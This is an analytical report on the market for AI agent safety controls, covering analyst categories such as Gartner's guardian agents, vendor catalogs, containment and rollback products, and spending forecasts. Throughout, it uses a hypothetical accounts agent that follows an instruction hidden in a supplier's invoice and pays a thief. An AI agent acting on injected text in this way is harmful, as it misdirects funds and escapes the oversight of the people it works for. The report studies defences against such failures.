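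Difficulty and incentives are also hard to separate because each affects the other. A control becomes easier to build as more engineers work on it, and few will work on something that nobody buys. After twenty years without a market, a fairly simple control might look like a hard research problem. The duplicate-payment check is a good test of whether market categories keep controls from being built, because it is easy to build, the company that needs it bears the loss from duplicate payments, and that company's own accounting system holds the data.

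## How analyst firms define and divide the market

Analyst firms define many of the market categories in business software. Gartner alone published 124 Magic Quadrants, covering 1,039 vendors, in the year to June 2026 (Woodyer, 2026, *Magic Quadrant Vendor Participation Report, 1Q26*). A Magic Quadrant is a chart that places the vendors in one market along two axes, ability to execute and completeness of vision. Buyers can quickly see which vendors Gartner considers leaders, even if they have never heard of most of the companies.

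### Inside the analyst firms

Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh have studied Gartner, Forrester and IDC for many years. In chapter 7 of *After Hype* (2026), they describe four steps in making a category. The first is framing, in which an analyst notices a group of related products, names it and draws a boundary around it, which makes it possible to estimate sales and growth. In allocating, the analyst decides which vendors belong inside. Vendors are eager to help, and one analyst recalled constant phone calls after a report on a fast-growing sector. In discriminating, the analyst chooses criteria that separate the vendors from one another. One analyst who used about 25 criteria picked them partly because they spread the vendors out, since a comparison that leaves everyone in the middle doesn't help anyone choose. In figuring, the analyst turns the results into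 a chart, such as a Magic Quadrant, a Forrester Wave or an IDC MarketScape.

A chart can show only so many vendors before it becomes hard to read, and this affects how analysts define a category. One analyst put the best number of vendors for a Magic Quadrant at about 15 to 25. Forrester's analysts aimed for 10 to 12 and IDC's for 10 to 15. When one category grew well past 15 vendors, the analyst responsible decided to split it into products for small businesses and products for large companies, although the products themselves had not separated in that way. Some vendors wanted to appear in only one of the two new categories, so the analyst considered admitting only those that took part in both.

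A category can also have too few vendors. Once a market is down to about five vendors, clients have little reason to call an analyst about it, and the analyst firm tends to drop it. Gartner did this with desktop productivity applications after Microsoft had beaten its rivals. This suggests that a useful agent safety control with only two sellers would struggle to get its own chart, and without one it might struggle to attract more sellers.

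The way Gartner divides customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track customers and sales, shows how closely market categories follow clients' questions. Gartner began with a single category for complete CRM suites. But by one analyst's estimate, 90% of clients' questions were about individual applications, such as software for running marketing campaigns. Gartner replaced the single category with 16 Magic Quadrants, covering the applications clients asked about most. Its analysts followed another 48 sub-markets internally without publicising them in the same way, and met about every 18 months to decide which to promote, merge or drop. Analysts may therefore know about a control that never appears on a chart their clients see.

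Pollock and Williams argue that analysts create some categories partly to serve their own business needs. A firm has to seem ahead of its clients and rivals, and one informant admitted that an analyst who has already named everything has to start renaming. These categories can matter a great deal to vendors. In an earlier study, the same researchers described a software producer that did little to place itself in Gartner's emerging CRM category and later lost a contract.

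That is a single case, and the producer may have had other weaknesses. Interviews and observation are good ways to learn how analysts work, but the informants are anonymous and are describing their own motives, and much of the detail comes from CRM in the 2000s. The fieldwork also covers only the analyst firms. It explains why a vendor would want to fit a category, but not whether the vendor's engineers then build anything different.

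### Naming the guardian agent

Gartner (2025) defined guardian agents as a category before AI agents were widely deployed. In June 2025, it forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Its definition covered both attacks and an agent's own mistakes, and it named three uses: reviewers check AI output, monitors track what agents do so that a person or program can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions. In a webinar poll of 147 technology managers that Gartner released with the forecast, 24% had deployed a few agents and only 4% had deployed more than a dozen. The poll may overstate deployment, because people who attend Gartner webinars are probably more interested in agents than most.

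Gartner followed this on 25 February 2026 with a *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*. The guide is for paying clients, and most public accounts of it come from vendors that appear in it. *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, an anonymous set of notes on a licensed copy, gives a fuller account and matches the vendors' accounts on the main points.

According to these notes, the forecast for 2030 had fallen to at least 6% of the agentic AI market, or more than $3 billion a year. The dollar figure appears to be 6% of a $52.6 billion estimate from another research company, MarketsandMarkets. If both forecasts cover the same market, Gartner cut the expected share by 40% to 60% in eight months. AgilePoint, a vendor in the guide, gives the $3 billion figure with an annual growth rate of 46% on its page *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*. The notes apply that rate to AI agents as a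 whole, so guardian agents would have to grow much faster for their share to rise as Gartner expects.

IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports that companies spend less than 1% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents, and that Gartner expects this share to reach 5 to 7% by 2028. Gartner also expects that by 2029 guardian agents will let more than 70% of companies do without about half of the older systems that protect their agents' activities. That would merge several existing categories into one. Pollock and Williams describe an analyst who coined the term "workforce optimisation" for four converging markets, which made three established terms redundant.

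### Which vendors belong

The notes divide the vendors into six segments:

| Segment | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent security and risk specialists | 21 | Zenity, Noma Security, Knostic |
| Agent identity | 10 | Okta, BeyondTrust, Microsoft Entra |
| AI agent development and governance platforms | 7 | AWS, Google Cloud, Salesforce |
| IT and security platform vendors | 6 | CrowdStrike, IBM, ServiceNow |
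| Business alignment and outcome optimisers | 3 | Wayfound, ChatSee, Avon AI |
| AI content governance | 3 | Bynder, Fujitsu, Markup.AI |

Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks each appear twice, so the 50 entries represent 48 companies. The list is probably incomplete. AGAT Software claims a place in the largest segment in its press release *Pragatix Guardian Agent listed in the Risk and Security Specialists category* (2026), but the notes don't include the company.

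Thirty-seven of the 50 entries are in the three segments that come from security, identity and IT management. Only three are in business alignment, where products check whether an agent is achieving what the business wanted. Yet Gartner forecasts in the guide, according to AgilePoint, that internal policy failures will cause 80% of unauthorised agent transactions through 2028. These failures include oversharing, misaligned behaviour and poorly limited access rights. Identity products can help with access rights, so the imbalance is smaller than it appears from the count. But an accounts agent can pay the same invoice twice even when its access rights are correct and nobody is attacking it.

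The count doesn't show that Gartner caused the imbalance. Analysts can only list companies that exist, and security companies may have entered the market first because they already had customers and sales staff. Categories could still prolong the imbalance by sending buyers with agent safety budgets to the same companies.

### What a guardian agent must include

Gartner requires features in three areas. The most detailed public list of them is in *Guardian Agent*, a companion page to the anonymous notes. Under visibility and traceability, a product must catalogue all agents, including unapproved ones, map what they connect to, record who owns each one and keep logs that reveal tampering. Under continuous assurance, it must track each agent's security, compliance and health. Under runtime inspection, it must judge whether an agent's actions match its intended goals, flag unusual activity and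 adjust to new information about threats.

Some of these requirements give vendors that want to qualify a reason to fix weaknesses in today's tracing tools, such as logs that an agent can alter and the lack of a field for who authorised the agent. The definition has also become stricter since June 2025, when Gartner counted a product that only monitored as a type of guardian agent. According to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, monitoring without enforcement no longer qualifies. The amount of enforcement required is less clear, because the companion page lists automatic blocking as common but not required.

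For the accounts agent, anomaly detection might flag two identical payments, and an alignment check might flag a sudden change of bank account. But the list doesn't include approval by a person, a spending limit, a way to reverse an action or a check on who owns the supplier's account. Rate limits, trial runs and rollback appear in the notes as controls on the guardian agent's own actions. It seems odd to recommend rollback for the guardian agent and not require it for the agents that move the money. The list may be incomplete, though, since it contains eight features and the identity vendor Orchid Security, writing in The Hacker News, counts nine in the guide.

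According to *Guardian Agent*, Gartner's definition also excludes programs that apply only fixed rules, even if they do the same supervisory work. A vendor could not qualify with just a rule that refuses a second payment against the same invoice number, although that rule would save the €4,200. It could include the rule in a larger product, since Gartner recommends trying fixed rules before using a language model to judge. But to qualify, it would also have to build the catalogue, the maps and the other required parts, which raises the cost of entering the market with one good control.

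Gartner also recommends that buyers favour guardian agents that are independent of the platform their agents run on, and Cato Networks, another vendor in the guide, repeats this advice on its website. The argument is that a cloud provider's controls usually stop at the edge of its own cloud. Makers of independent products, who stand to gain from the advice, agree with it, while platform makers continue to build controls into their platforms.

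### From a list to a chart

Gartner covers guardian agents in a Market Guide, not a Magic Quadrant. According to its *FAQ*, Gartner reserves Magic Quadrants for markets that are "established, distinct and viable" and may publish a Market Guide when a market is emerging or very mature. A Market Guide describes representative vendors without ranking them. That suits this market because a chart of 50 vendors would be hard to read, and because the market is still young. In a passage of the guide that Orchid quotes, Gartner describes most deployments as prototypes or pilots.

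Gartner did draw a chart for a neighbouring category, AI agent management platforms. It published an overview of the category on 30 July 2026, according to XMPro (2026), a vendor that the overview names as an example. The chart, the category's first Magic Quadrant, followed in October. *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management* (Quickenden, 2026) copies text from the report in which Gartner defines these platforms as software that manages agents "independent of the execution environment" and combines security, governance and control of spending.

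*IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026) lists 13 companies in its chart caption, including Microsoft, IBM, ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce. None of the 21 security specialists in the notes on the February guide is among them. Cisco's AI Defense isn't on the chart either, according to Quickenden, who works with that product. The specialists may have failed to qualify, or they may sell something else. A buyer who starts with the chart, which ranks vendors while the guide does not, will see mainly companies that also sell agents or the platforms agents run on.

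Gartner's use of "independent" has also shifted. In a February report, the word described oversight separate from the agent platform. In an October report, which named Microsoft a Leader, it described software that can manage agents wherever they run. Microsoft's Agent 365 can discover agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms, but it is a built-in control when it supervises Microsoft's own agents. Gartner hasn't contradicted itself, because the reports cover different markets, but a busy buyer could easily miss the change in meaning.

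These categories overlap with older ones. Gartner published a separate guide to AI gateways in 2025. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Gateways* lists the guide's three types of vendor: makers of older gateway software who have added AI features, AI platforms with gateways built in, and specialists with open-source products. More categories may already be merging. *Complimentary Gartner® Report*, from the vendor OneReach.ai, cites a Gartner forecast that agent management platforms will absorb "fragmented tool providers" and apply guardrails to half of all interactions between agents by 2030.

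Narrower products may get more attention in future. In *Gartner’s Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence*, Rockhold describes a new format, the Start-Up Market Quadrant, for young companies with one or two capabilities instead of a complete product. If Gartner used it for agent safety, a company that sold only checks on agents' payments could appear on a chart, provided it had enough competitors.

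### Whether vendors changed their products

Vendors quickly adopted Gartner's vocabulary. AGAT Software's May press release promotes Pragatix Guardian Agent, which offers monitoring, policy enforcement and gateway controls. DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* presents the new category from the viewpoint of a company that sells protection against insider risk, meaning harm by a company's own staff. The same web page still advertises Gartner's 2020 guide to insider risk. The consultancy Deloitte also uses Gartner's terms "reviewers" and "protectors" in a design for loan operations, in which guardian agents check payoff figures and email summaries for errors and missing information. In practice, then, the category covers quality control as well as protection against attacks.

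A new label doesn't prove that anyone changed a product. AGAT doesn't say when it named its product or whether it added any functions at the time. Orchid does say that Gartner's features helped shape its five principles for using agents safely. But Orchid sells identity software, and its principles focus heavily on identity, including a human sponsor for each agent, temporary permissions and good account management. It seems to have interpreted the category to fit the product it already had.

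Microsoft's plans for Agent 365 are a slightly stronger sign that analysts' criteria influence what vendors build. Gartner includes control of spending in its definition of an agent management platform, and considers Microsoft's cost features less mature than its security features. It also lists better cost management among Microsoft's near-term priorities. Microsoft may be responding to Gartner's criteria, or to customers worried about their AI bills.

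Dated release notes would be a better test. If the vendors in the February guide added agent catalogues and ownership records that spring and similar vendors outside it did not, the guide probably had an effect. If both groups added them at the same rate, customers were probably asking for them anyway. No such comparison exists yet, so for agent safety, the claim that Gartner's categories change products, and not just their names, is plausible but unproven.

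### A different division

KuppingerCole, a European analyst firm, divided much of the same market differently three months before Gartner's guide appeared. In *Generative AI Defense*, Care (2025) groups vendors by the layer they protect. One group inspects the prompts that go into a model, a second filters its output, a third protects the model itself from tampering and theft, and a fourth prevents data leaks. Care rates nine vendors and names 15 more to watch. Only seven of these 24 appear in the notes on Gartner's guide: IBM, Microsoft, NeuralTrust, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, PlainID and Straiker.

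The reports differ partly because Care covers generative AI in general and Gartner covers agents. Still, a company that wanted to protect its accounts agent in early 2026 could have ended up with a very different shortlist depending on which report it used. KuppingerCole's layers follow the path of text and data through a model, so guardrails are prominent and agent identity has no group of its own. Gartner's segments are based on the kind of company that sells the product. Neither report has a category for checking that a payment is correct.

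Care says most of the products can detect basic prompt injection, but indirect injection, the kind hidden in the printing firm's invoice, remains "largely unprotected", as do attacks that unfold over several steps. Compliance reporting tools are also weak, and many vendors overstate their integrations with other systems. Care tells vendors that whoever fills these gaps first will win significant market share. An analyst can therefore direct investment towards missing controls as well as away from them, at least when the gap lies inside a category the firm already covers.

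### Whose questions count

Analysts' work helps buyers. A company can't test 50 products before it lets an agent pay invoices, and few of its staff would know what to test, so a shared category name and a list of criteria save a lot of searching. Analysts also warn buyers about well-known vendors. Gartner named Microsoft a Leader but cautioned that customers need an expensive Microsoft licence before they can buy Agent 365, that the product could tie them more closely to Microsoft, and that agents from other platforms get weaker controls.

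The charts help less with the problem Grigg described, in which neither buyers nor sellers know whether a security product works. A vendor's ability to execute and completeness of vision may be related to the quality of its product, but neither measures how many attacks or mistakes the product stops.

Gartner earns money from buyers, who pay for advice, and from vendors, who license copies of its reports to attract customers. AgilePoint and Bigeye, for instance, offer its guardian agent guide as a free download. Gartner has also offered self-assessment tools for the heads of technology companies, on subjects such as launching a product. Its *Corrections 2026* (2026) records that it retired several of them in September.

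The same list includes a note that Gartner published on 1 June 2026, *ServiceNow AI Control Tower Will Not End Agentic AI Sprawl*. Gartner retracted it the next day and republished it on 15 June after "additional review from the vendor". It kept the critical title and doesn't say what, if anything, changed. ServiceNow may only have corrected errors. In March, Gartner put a note about Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code through an external review and then republished it unchanged. These cases show that vendors can get Gartner to consider their input after publication, but not that they can pay for a more favorable assessment.

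The fieldwork suggests a different bias, toward the questions clients ask. Analysts told Pollock and Williams that they serve the client who is asking for help, and Gartner has published quarterly statistics on the topics and vendors that clients ask about. But the people who would receive fake invoices from a hijacked accounts agent aren't calling Gartner about agent security. A finance manager who worries about paying a bill twice may well be a client, but would probably ask about accounting software and reach a different analyst. Categories that closely follow clients' questions will tend to reproduce how those clients divide their budgets.

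## What the products on sale cover and leave out

Gartner's guide shows which companies sell guardian agents, but not how many products offer each kind of control. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, and Sounil Yu, who devised an earlier chart for sorting security products, have counted the products in their AI Defense Matrix Catalog. In July 2026 it listed 239 that defend AI systems. Almost half protect the text and data a model handles while it runs, and only two help a company recover after something goes wrong.

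### A grid of 48 cells

The catalog sorts products with the AI Defense Matrix, a grid with eight rows for kinds of AI asset and six columns for security functions. The functions come from the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In the agent identities row of Zeltser and Yu's *The AI Defense Matrix*, governing means setting a policy for the identities, identifying means keeping an inventory of them, and protecting includes issuing credentials that expire quickly. Detecting means watching how agents behave, responding means revoking credentials, and recovering means issuing new ones.

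A coverage claim matches one product to one cell. A guardrail that blocks hidden instructions in invoices and also alerts the security team to them counts as two claims, one for protecting runtime data and one for detecting attacks on it. Only 16 products in the catalog have exactly one claim, according to Zeltser.

Zeltser and Yu list a product only if it is generally available or in public preview, and they use AI tools to compare vendors' claims with public sources. Zeltser explains that this excludes features that exist only in press releases, as well as products that use AI to defend ordinary networks. This method can't establish whether a control works. They would credit a guardrail with the same claim whether it missed one attack in ten or nine in ten, provided public sources describe the feature.

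The rows, which list the assets, are less settled than the columns. Writing for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser said that he and Yu were not certain they had grouped the eight assets correctly. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* gives a later version with two rows renamed. Regrouping the assets would change the totals for each one, but it wouldn't change whether a product detects attacks or recovers from them.

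### Crowded cells and empty cells

Four assets attract most of the products:

| Asset | In the accounts agent | Coverage claims | Examples of response | Examples of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime AI data | The invoice text and the agent's memory | 244 | End the session; isolate a document source | Restore the document database |
| Orchestration tools | The framework, its instructions and plugins | 212 | Disable a plugin | Return to earlier instructions or settings |
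| Agent identities | The agent's account and access tokens | 142 | Revoke credentials; quarantine the agent | Issue a new identity |
| AI model | The language model | 116 | Roll back the model | Restore a version or change provider |

The other rows are the platforms that run AI models, AI-generated code, gateways, and training data.

The catalog has 312 claims for protecting, 302 for detecting and 202 for identifying. Only nine products cover any kind of response, and only two cover recovery. The first three figures count claims rather than products, so a product that protects three assets is counted three times. But even if every response and recovery product covered all eight assets, response would have only 72 claims and recovery 16.

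More than a quarter of the 48 cells (at least 13) are empty, but an empty cell isn't always a gap. Zeltser and Yu label three of the 16 response and recovery cells "generic" because ordinary tools for restoring a server or a network should be enough. The govern column is sparse partly because the catalog excludes general software for managing risk and compliance.

The totals may also overstate coverage in the crowded cells. According to Zeltser's buyer's guide, about a third of all claims are for a secondary feature rather than the product's main purpose. The guide also cites Frank Wang, who writes the newsletter Frankly Speaking, as saying that the industry has yet to work out which guardrails it should enforce. Even so, vendors already sell more than a hundred products that cover runtime data, much as in Grigg's market for silver bullets.

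Vendors' existing businesses partly explain what their products cover. Companies that scanned human-written code now scan AI-generated code, and companies that protected stored data now protect training data. Startups had more opportunity with the four assets in the table, which have no close equivalent in older software, though established firms compete there too.

The duplicate-payment check doesn't fit anywhere in the grid. Zeltser and Yu create a row only for an asset that needs AI-specific defences, and NIST defines detection as finding possible attacks and compromises. A rule against paying the same invoice twice is ordinary accounting logic, and it guards against a mistake, not an attack. Its absence from the catalog is therefore not evidence of how many companies have one. Their accounting software may include the rule, or their own engineers may have written it. A catalog of products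 leaves out the controls that companies build for themselves, and they probably build the simplest ones most often.

### A second count

The Agent Security Index focuses on agents. Its report *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) counted 83 tools in six categories. By 20 November, the index listed 102 tools.

| Category | Tools, 24 October | Open-source share, 24 October | Tools, 20 November |
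|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and prompt-injection firewalls | 16 | 31% | 17 |
| Agent identity and authorisation | 15 | 13% | 16 |
| MCP gateways and scanners | 14 | 79% | 17 |
| Red teaming and evaluation | 14 | 64% | 16 |
| Runtime security and posture | 12 | 8% | 23 |
| Audit and observability | 12 | 75% | 13 |

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The runtime category covers platforms that discover a company's agents, watch them and enforce policy, which is close to what Gartner calls guardian agents. The open-source share includes commercial products that have an open-source edition.

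Eleven of the 14 MCP tools were open source, compared with two of the 15 identity tools and one of the 12 runtime tools. This split roughly matches who chooses the tools. An engineer can install a free gateway or tracing tool without purchase approval. Identity and runtime products go mainly to security teams, which have budgets and want a supplier to call when something breaks. Technical reasons could also explain the split. MCP is an open standard, so a few developers can build a gateway for it, while an identity product has to work with whatever account systems a company already runs. The categories are also small enough that reclassifying one MCP tool would change the open-source share in its category by seven percentage points.

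In November, open-source tools still made up a larger share of the red teaming listings than of the runtime security and identity listings. Ten of the 16 tools in *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* are open source, compared with three of 24 on the index's *Agent runtime security & posture* page and two of 16 on its *Agent identity & authorization* page.

Prices are harder to find than licences. In October, nine of the 12 runtime tools and half of the guardrails had no public price on record. A buyer who can't judge the quality of a guardrail may also have to talk to a salesperson to compare prices.

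It is unclear who runs the Agent Security Index, so its findings need support from elsewhere. Prompt Security, a guardrail vendor owned by the security company SentinelOne, publishes a much larger list, the *AI Security Startups Map*. It gives a total of 466 companies in 14 categories, although a counter on the same page shows 228. Companies can appear in several categories, and the largest are observability and governance, with 304 companies, and runtime protection and guardrails, with 237. Neither list has a category for response or recovery, which is consistent with Zeltser and Yu's count. All three sources depend heavily on how vendors describe themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate surveys would provide. Prompt Security also classifies 32% of the companies it lists as older security vendors that have repositioned themselves for AI, in some cases without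 changing their names.

The index's growth is also hard to interpret. Eleven of the 19 tools it added between 24 October and 20 November are in the runtime category, which nearly doubled. Some of these may be new products, but the index also adds some existing products late. It added the identity product PlainID on 19 October, although the notes on Gartner's February guide already included the company.

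A listing also doesn't show that anyone uses a tool. The guardrails listed in November include LLM Guard, whose developers archived it in July, and Vigil, whose code last changed in January 2024. Each counts as much as a widely used cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Lab tests of the products are planned, but the index still marks the results as pending.

### Stopping an agent

Suppose the accounts agent has followed the hidden instruction in the printing firm's invoice and is now sending payments to a thief. Someone notices. Stopping it takes more than closing a program:

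1. Find every running copy of the agent and halt its loop, so that it requests no more payments.
2. Revoke its credentials. A token that the accounting system has already accepted may keep working until it expires, and another agent may still be acting on the first one's behalf.
3. Find out which requests were in progress. The bank may have accepted a payment that the accounting system has not yet recorded.
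4. Remove the invoice from the mailbox and from the agent's memory. Otherwise a restarted agent can read the same instruction and begin again.

Several products handle parts of this. Aembit, an identity vendor in the Agent Security Index, gives an agent that works for an employee its own identity, so the company can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. OpenShell, an open-source product from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs each agent in a separate sandbox. In late October, it added the ability to suspend and resume an agent. Suspending an agent is often better than shutting it down, because it may preserve evidence of what the agent was doing. On 3 November, the security company CrowdStrike added a "kill switch" that blocks access to chosen AI models at a gateway.

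The kill switch is quick, but it presumably stops every agent behind that gateway that depends on the chosen model, including agents that were working properly. It could also stop the accounts agent after the bank has accepted the €4,200 but before the agent marks the invoice as paid. When the agent restarts, it will find the invoice still marked unpaid and could pay it again, so safe containment also depends on a duplicate-payment check.

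### Undoing what it did

To reverse an agent's changes, a company needs a record that separates them from other people's changes, a copy of the earlier data, and permission to write that data back. It also has to know what happened after the agent made its changes. *AI Resilience Part 5*, published in December 2026 by the backup vendor HYCU, gives an example in which an agent wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. A planning system then recalculates the quarterly forecast, and another program reassigns staff. By the time someone discovers the mistake an hour later, a salesperson has added notes from an important meeting to the same record.

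Restoring the old record could erase the notes, and correcting only the opportunity could leave the forecast and the staffing plan wrong. HYCU distinguishes rollback, which returns something to an earlier state, from recovery, which starts by deciding what should be true now. Some steps can't be reversed and need a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the original.

Restoring a database does not reverse a bank transfer. If the company restored its accounting database to the hour before the theft, it would recover the supplier's correct account number but not the €4,200, and its books would show the invoice as unpaid. To get the money back, someone has to ask the bank to recall the transfer, and the thief may have emptied the account by then.

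The products available so far mostly restore data and settings. Rubrik, a data security company, released its Agent Cloud for Anthropic's programming and office agents in June. *Rubrik turns its platform into an AI agent and ships Agent Cloud* (Riley, 2026) reports that a feature called Agent Rewind reverses unintended actions by any agent, and that Rubrik billed it as the only one in the industry. The product also stores unalterable copies of code repositories separately, so a company can restore its code after an agent deletes every branch. Another feature saves versions of the instructions and tool permissions that govern an agent, and flags suspicious changes to them. Zeltser counts Rubrik's rollback among the few recovery and response products, along with Hirundo's machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. Unlearning might repair a model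 trained on poisoned data, but it wouldn't reverse a payment an agent had made.

Other backup companies have followed. Cohesity launched Agent Resilience in September with support for agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform, and plans to support Microsoft's and Google's platforms (Cohesity, 2026). Commvault's AgentRecover looks for agents, maps the tools and data each one uses, and is meant to roll back an unwanted change along with everything that depends on it. Commvault added support for Microsoft's and Amazon's agent platforms in November (Kovar, 2026, *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery*). Rubrik's claim to have the only such feature may have been fair in June, but Commvault now advertises a similar one. The HYCU example is a good test for all of these products, because mapping the connections between systems doesn't show which of the later changes a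 company should keep.

### Why so few products respond or recover

Zeltser thinks few products cover response and recovery because that work depends on people. Yu had noticed a similar pattern in ordinary cybersecurity, where technology does much to identify and protect assets, and people matter more at each later stage. The shift is sharper in the AI catalog, where product coverage drops steeply after detection. When Zeltser and Yu searched for response and recovery products, they mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. Zeltser advises companies to rely on their staff, written plans and existing recovery software, and to make a named person responsible for any cell that no product covers.

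The HYCU example partly supports this explanation, because only someone who knows the business can decide whether to reverse the staffing plan. But people also do a task themselves when nobody has built a tool for it, so the amount of human work can't by itself explain why the tools are missing. Much of the work also needs little judgement once someone has decided to act. Software can revoke a credential, suspend a sandbox or restore a deleted repository, and backup companies had sold recovery software for years before agents arrived. Dependence on people therefore helps explain why a recovery product does only part of the job, but it is a weaker explanation for why so few vendors had offered one by July.

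Commercial incentives don't explain the shortage very well either, at least for damage inside the buyer's own systems. A company whose agent deletes its code bears the loss itself. It can test a rollback product by deleting a practice repository, and it benefits even if no other company buys the product. Competition should work under these conditions. Between September and November, Cohesity launched a recovery product, Commvault extended one, and CrowdStrike and NVIDIA added ways to stop agents. Alspach lists intervening when agents go astray as one of the year's main themes in AI security products.

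The market looks young and still catching up, and demand may still be small. Kevin Cronin, who runs a company that resells Commvault's products, told Kovar that customers had not talked about the problem much yet, though he expected them to. Vendors are less patient, and in Kovar's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), Cohesity's chief executive, Sanjay Poonen, calls fast recovery at least as important as detection and prevention. His view is unsurprising, since Cohesity sells backup.

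Existing markets still influence what the new products do. Backup companies restore databases, code and settings because they already copy them. Identity and security companies cut off credentials and network access. A product that recovers mistaken payments would have to work with banks, and neither group has an obvious reason to start with one.

The incentive problem becomes more serious when the damage spreads outside the company. If a hijacked accounts agent emails fake invoices to customers, restoring a backup won't unsend them. A product could still use the agent's trace to identify the recipients and warn them, which seems much easier than untangling a sales forecast. But most of the savings would go to the customers, who aren't the ones buying the product, and the same is true of preventing the fake invoices.

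## Who pays for agent safety controls

Companies will spend about $2.8 billion on securing AI systems in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027, according to a forecast that Gartner (2026) published in August. The forecast covers AI systems of all kinds, including chatbots, and names four segments:

| Segment | 2026, $ million | 2027, $ million | Growth in 2027 | Competition Gartner expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
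| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% | A wave of startups |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% | A wave of startups |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% | Major vendors keep their lead |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% | Major vendors keep their lead |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% | Not stated |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% | |

Roughly, application security protects the AI software a company builds or runs, and usage control governs which AI tools its employees use and what they put into them.

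The largest line is "other", at 48% of the 2026 total, and Gartner doesn't say in its announcement what that line contains. Agent identity, observability and recovery have no segments of their own. They could be part of "other", but some of the spending on them is probably counted in different forecasts. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade*, which draws on Gartner's paid reports, lists access management and identity governance as separate lines of general security spending. If a company upgrades its Microsoft licence to control its agents' access, Gartner may well count the money there. Gartner's forecast of AI spending also has a line for AI observability and governance tools, which reaches $3.9 billion in 2030 and is additional to the money for securing AI. Rubrik and Commvault sell recovery alongside ordinary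 backup, so it may not appear in any AI forecast.

This makes the table a poor guide to which controls lack funding. A company could buy a guardrail, an identity product, a tracing tool and a rollback product for the same accounts agent, and each purchase could be counted in a different total.

### A small share of a large budget

Gartner expects companies to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, so securing AI accounts for a little over 1% of it. Comparing it with spending on agents takes more care, because forecasts differ in what they count as an agent. Gartner's own AI forecast, as Software Strategies Blog reports it, at least uses the same years and the same forecaster for both sides:

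| | Agentic AI in business software | Securing AI | Securing AI per dollar of agentic software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $88.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.7 cents |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.08 trillion | $16.4 billion | 1.5 cents |

Spending on securing AI would grow about elevenfold in five years, slightly less than spending on the software it protects. The blog calls this an exposure gap. Companies may be spending too little on security, but the falling ratio of security spending to software spending doesn't prove it. The approval step in Microsoft's payables agent is a safety control, but whatever customers pay for it presumably counts as spending on agent software. Built-in controls therefore lower the ratio even when they work well.

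Gartner first included spending on securing AI in its security forecast in June 2026, so nobody can yet check how accurate that part of the forecast is. Four successive Gartner estimates of total security spending in 2026 were within 2% of each other, which shows consistency rather than accuracy. Vendors' accounts offer a partial check. Software Strategies Blog found that ten of 17 listed security vendors had recently grown faster than the 12.7% Gartner forecasts for the market, with a median of 17.3%. Part of the difference arises because Gartner also counts consulting and other services, which grow more slowly. A similar check on agent controls would require vendors to report revenue from those controls separately, and a vendor that sells them as part of a larger licence may not know the figure.

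Estimates of the AI security market differ more because of definitions than forecasting errors. The *AI Security Capital Markets Report* (2026) from Momentum Cyber, an investment bank that advises on security deals, puts the market at $38 billion in 2026, more than 13 times Gartner's figure for securing AI. Gartner also publishes a $49 billion figure for 2026, which covers ordinary security products with AI built in, such as a firewall that uses AI to spot intruders. Both kinds of product are called "AI security", but only products for securing AI address problems such as an accounts agent paying the wrong supplier.

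The forecasts are still useful for comparing segments that one firm has defined and measured in the same way. They also show vendors and investors which categories Gartner considers worth measuring, and payment checks for agents are not among them.

### What investors pay for

Startups often build a control with investors' money before any customer pays for it. Mike Privette, who tracks investment in security companies, found that AI security made up 9% of cybersecurity funding deals over three years but only 3% of the dollars, as Zeltser reports. The average AI security deal was therefore about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal. Privette's count includes both products that secure AI and products that use AI for security, so the share for products that secure agents must be smaller. Privette takes the figures as a sign that established vendors are absorbing AI security, as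 they did with cloud security.

In more recent data, by contrast, AI security accounted for more than one in three seed deals for American cybersecurity startups in the third quarter of 2026, and most of the AI security startups were working on securing agents. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) summarises these figures, which come from the investment firm DataTribe. DataTribe defined AI security more narrowly than Privette did, putting startups that use AI to run security operations in a separate category.

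The two findings are compatible. DataTribe covered one country for one quarter, while Privette covered three years. Seed deals are also a startup's first and smallest, so a field full of new companies will have many deals but little money. The many deals do suggest that investors expect demand for agent security to grow, which fits the explanation that controls are missing because the market is young. If that explanation is right, some of today's gaps should start to close when these startups release their products.

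Momentum Cyber divides the deals it has recorded since 2022 into 12 categories, none of which is for recovery. AI governance had 114 deals and identity had 104. Runtime control, which includes sandboxes and limits on agents' tools, had just over 40. The category that covers guardrails had the fewest, at 35, although products that protect runtime data are the most common kind in Zeltser and Yu's catalog. One possible reason is that established vendors can add guardrails to products they already sell without raising money.

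Momentum Cyber reports that investors have put more than $15 billion into AI security since 2022, but the funding rounds in its quarterly chart add up to only about $8.8 billion. The difference probably comes from acquisitions and from companies that appear in several categories, since the 12 categories contain 747 deals and the quarterly chart only 501. The bank also earns money from deals in this market, so it may favor the larger figure.

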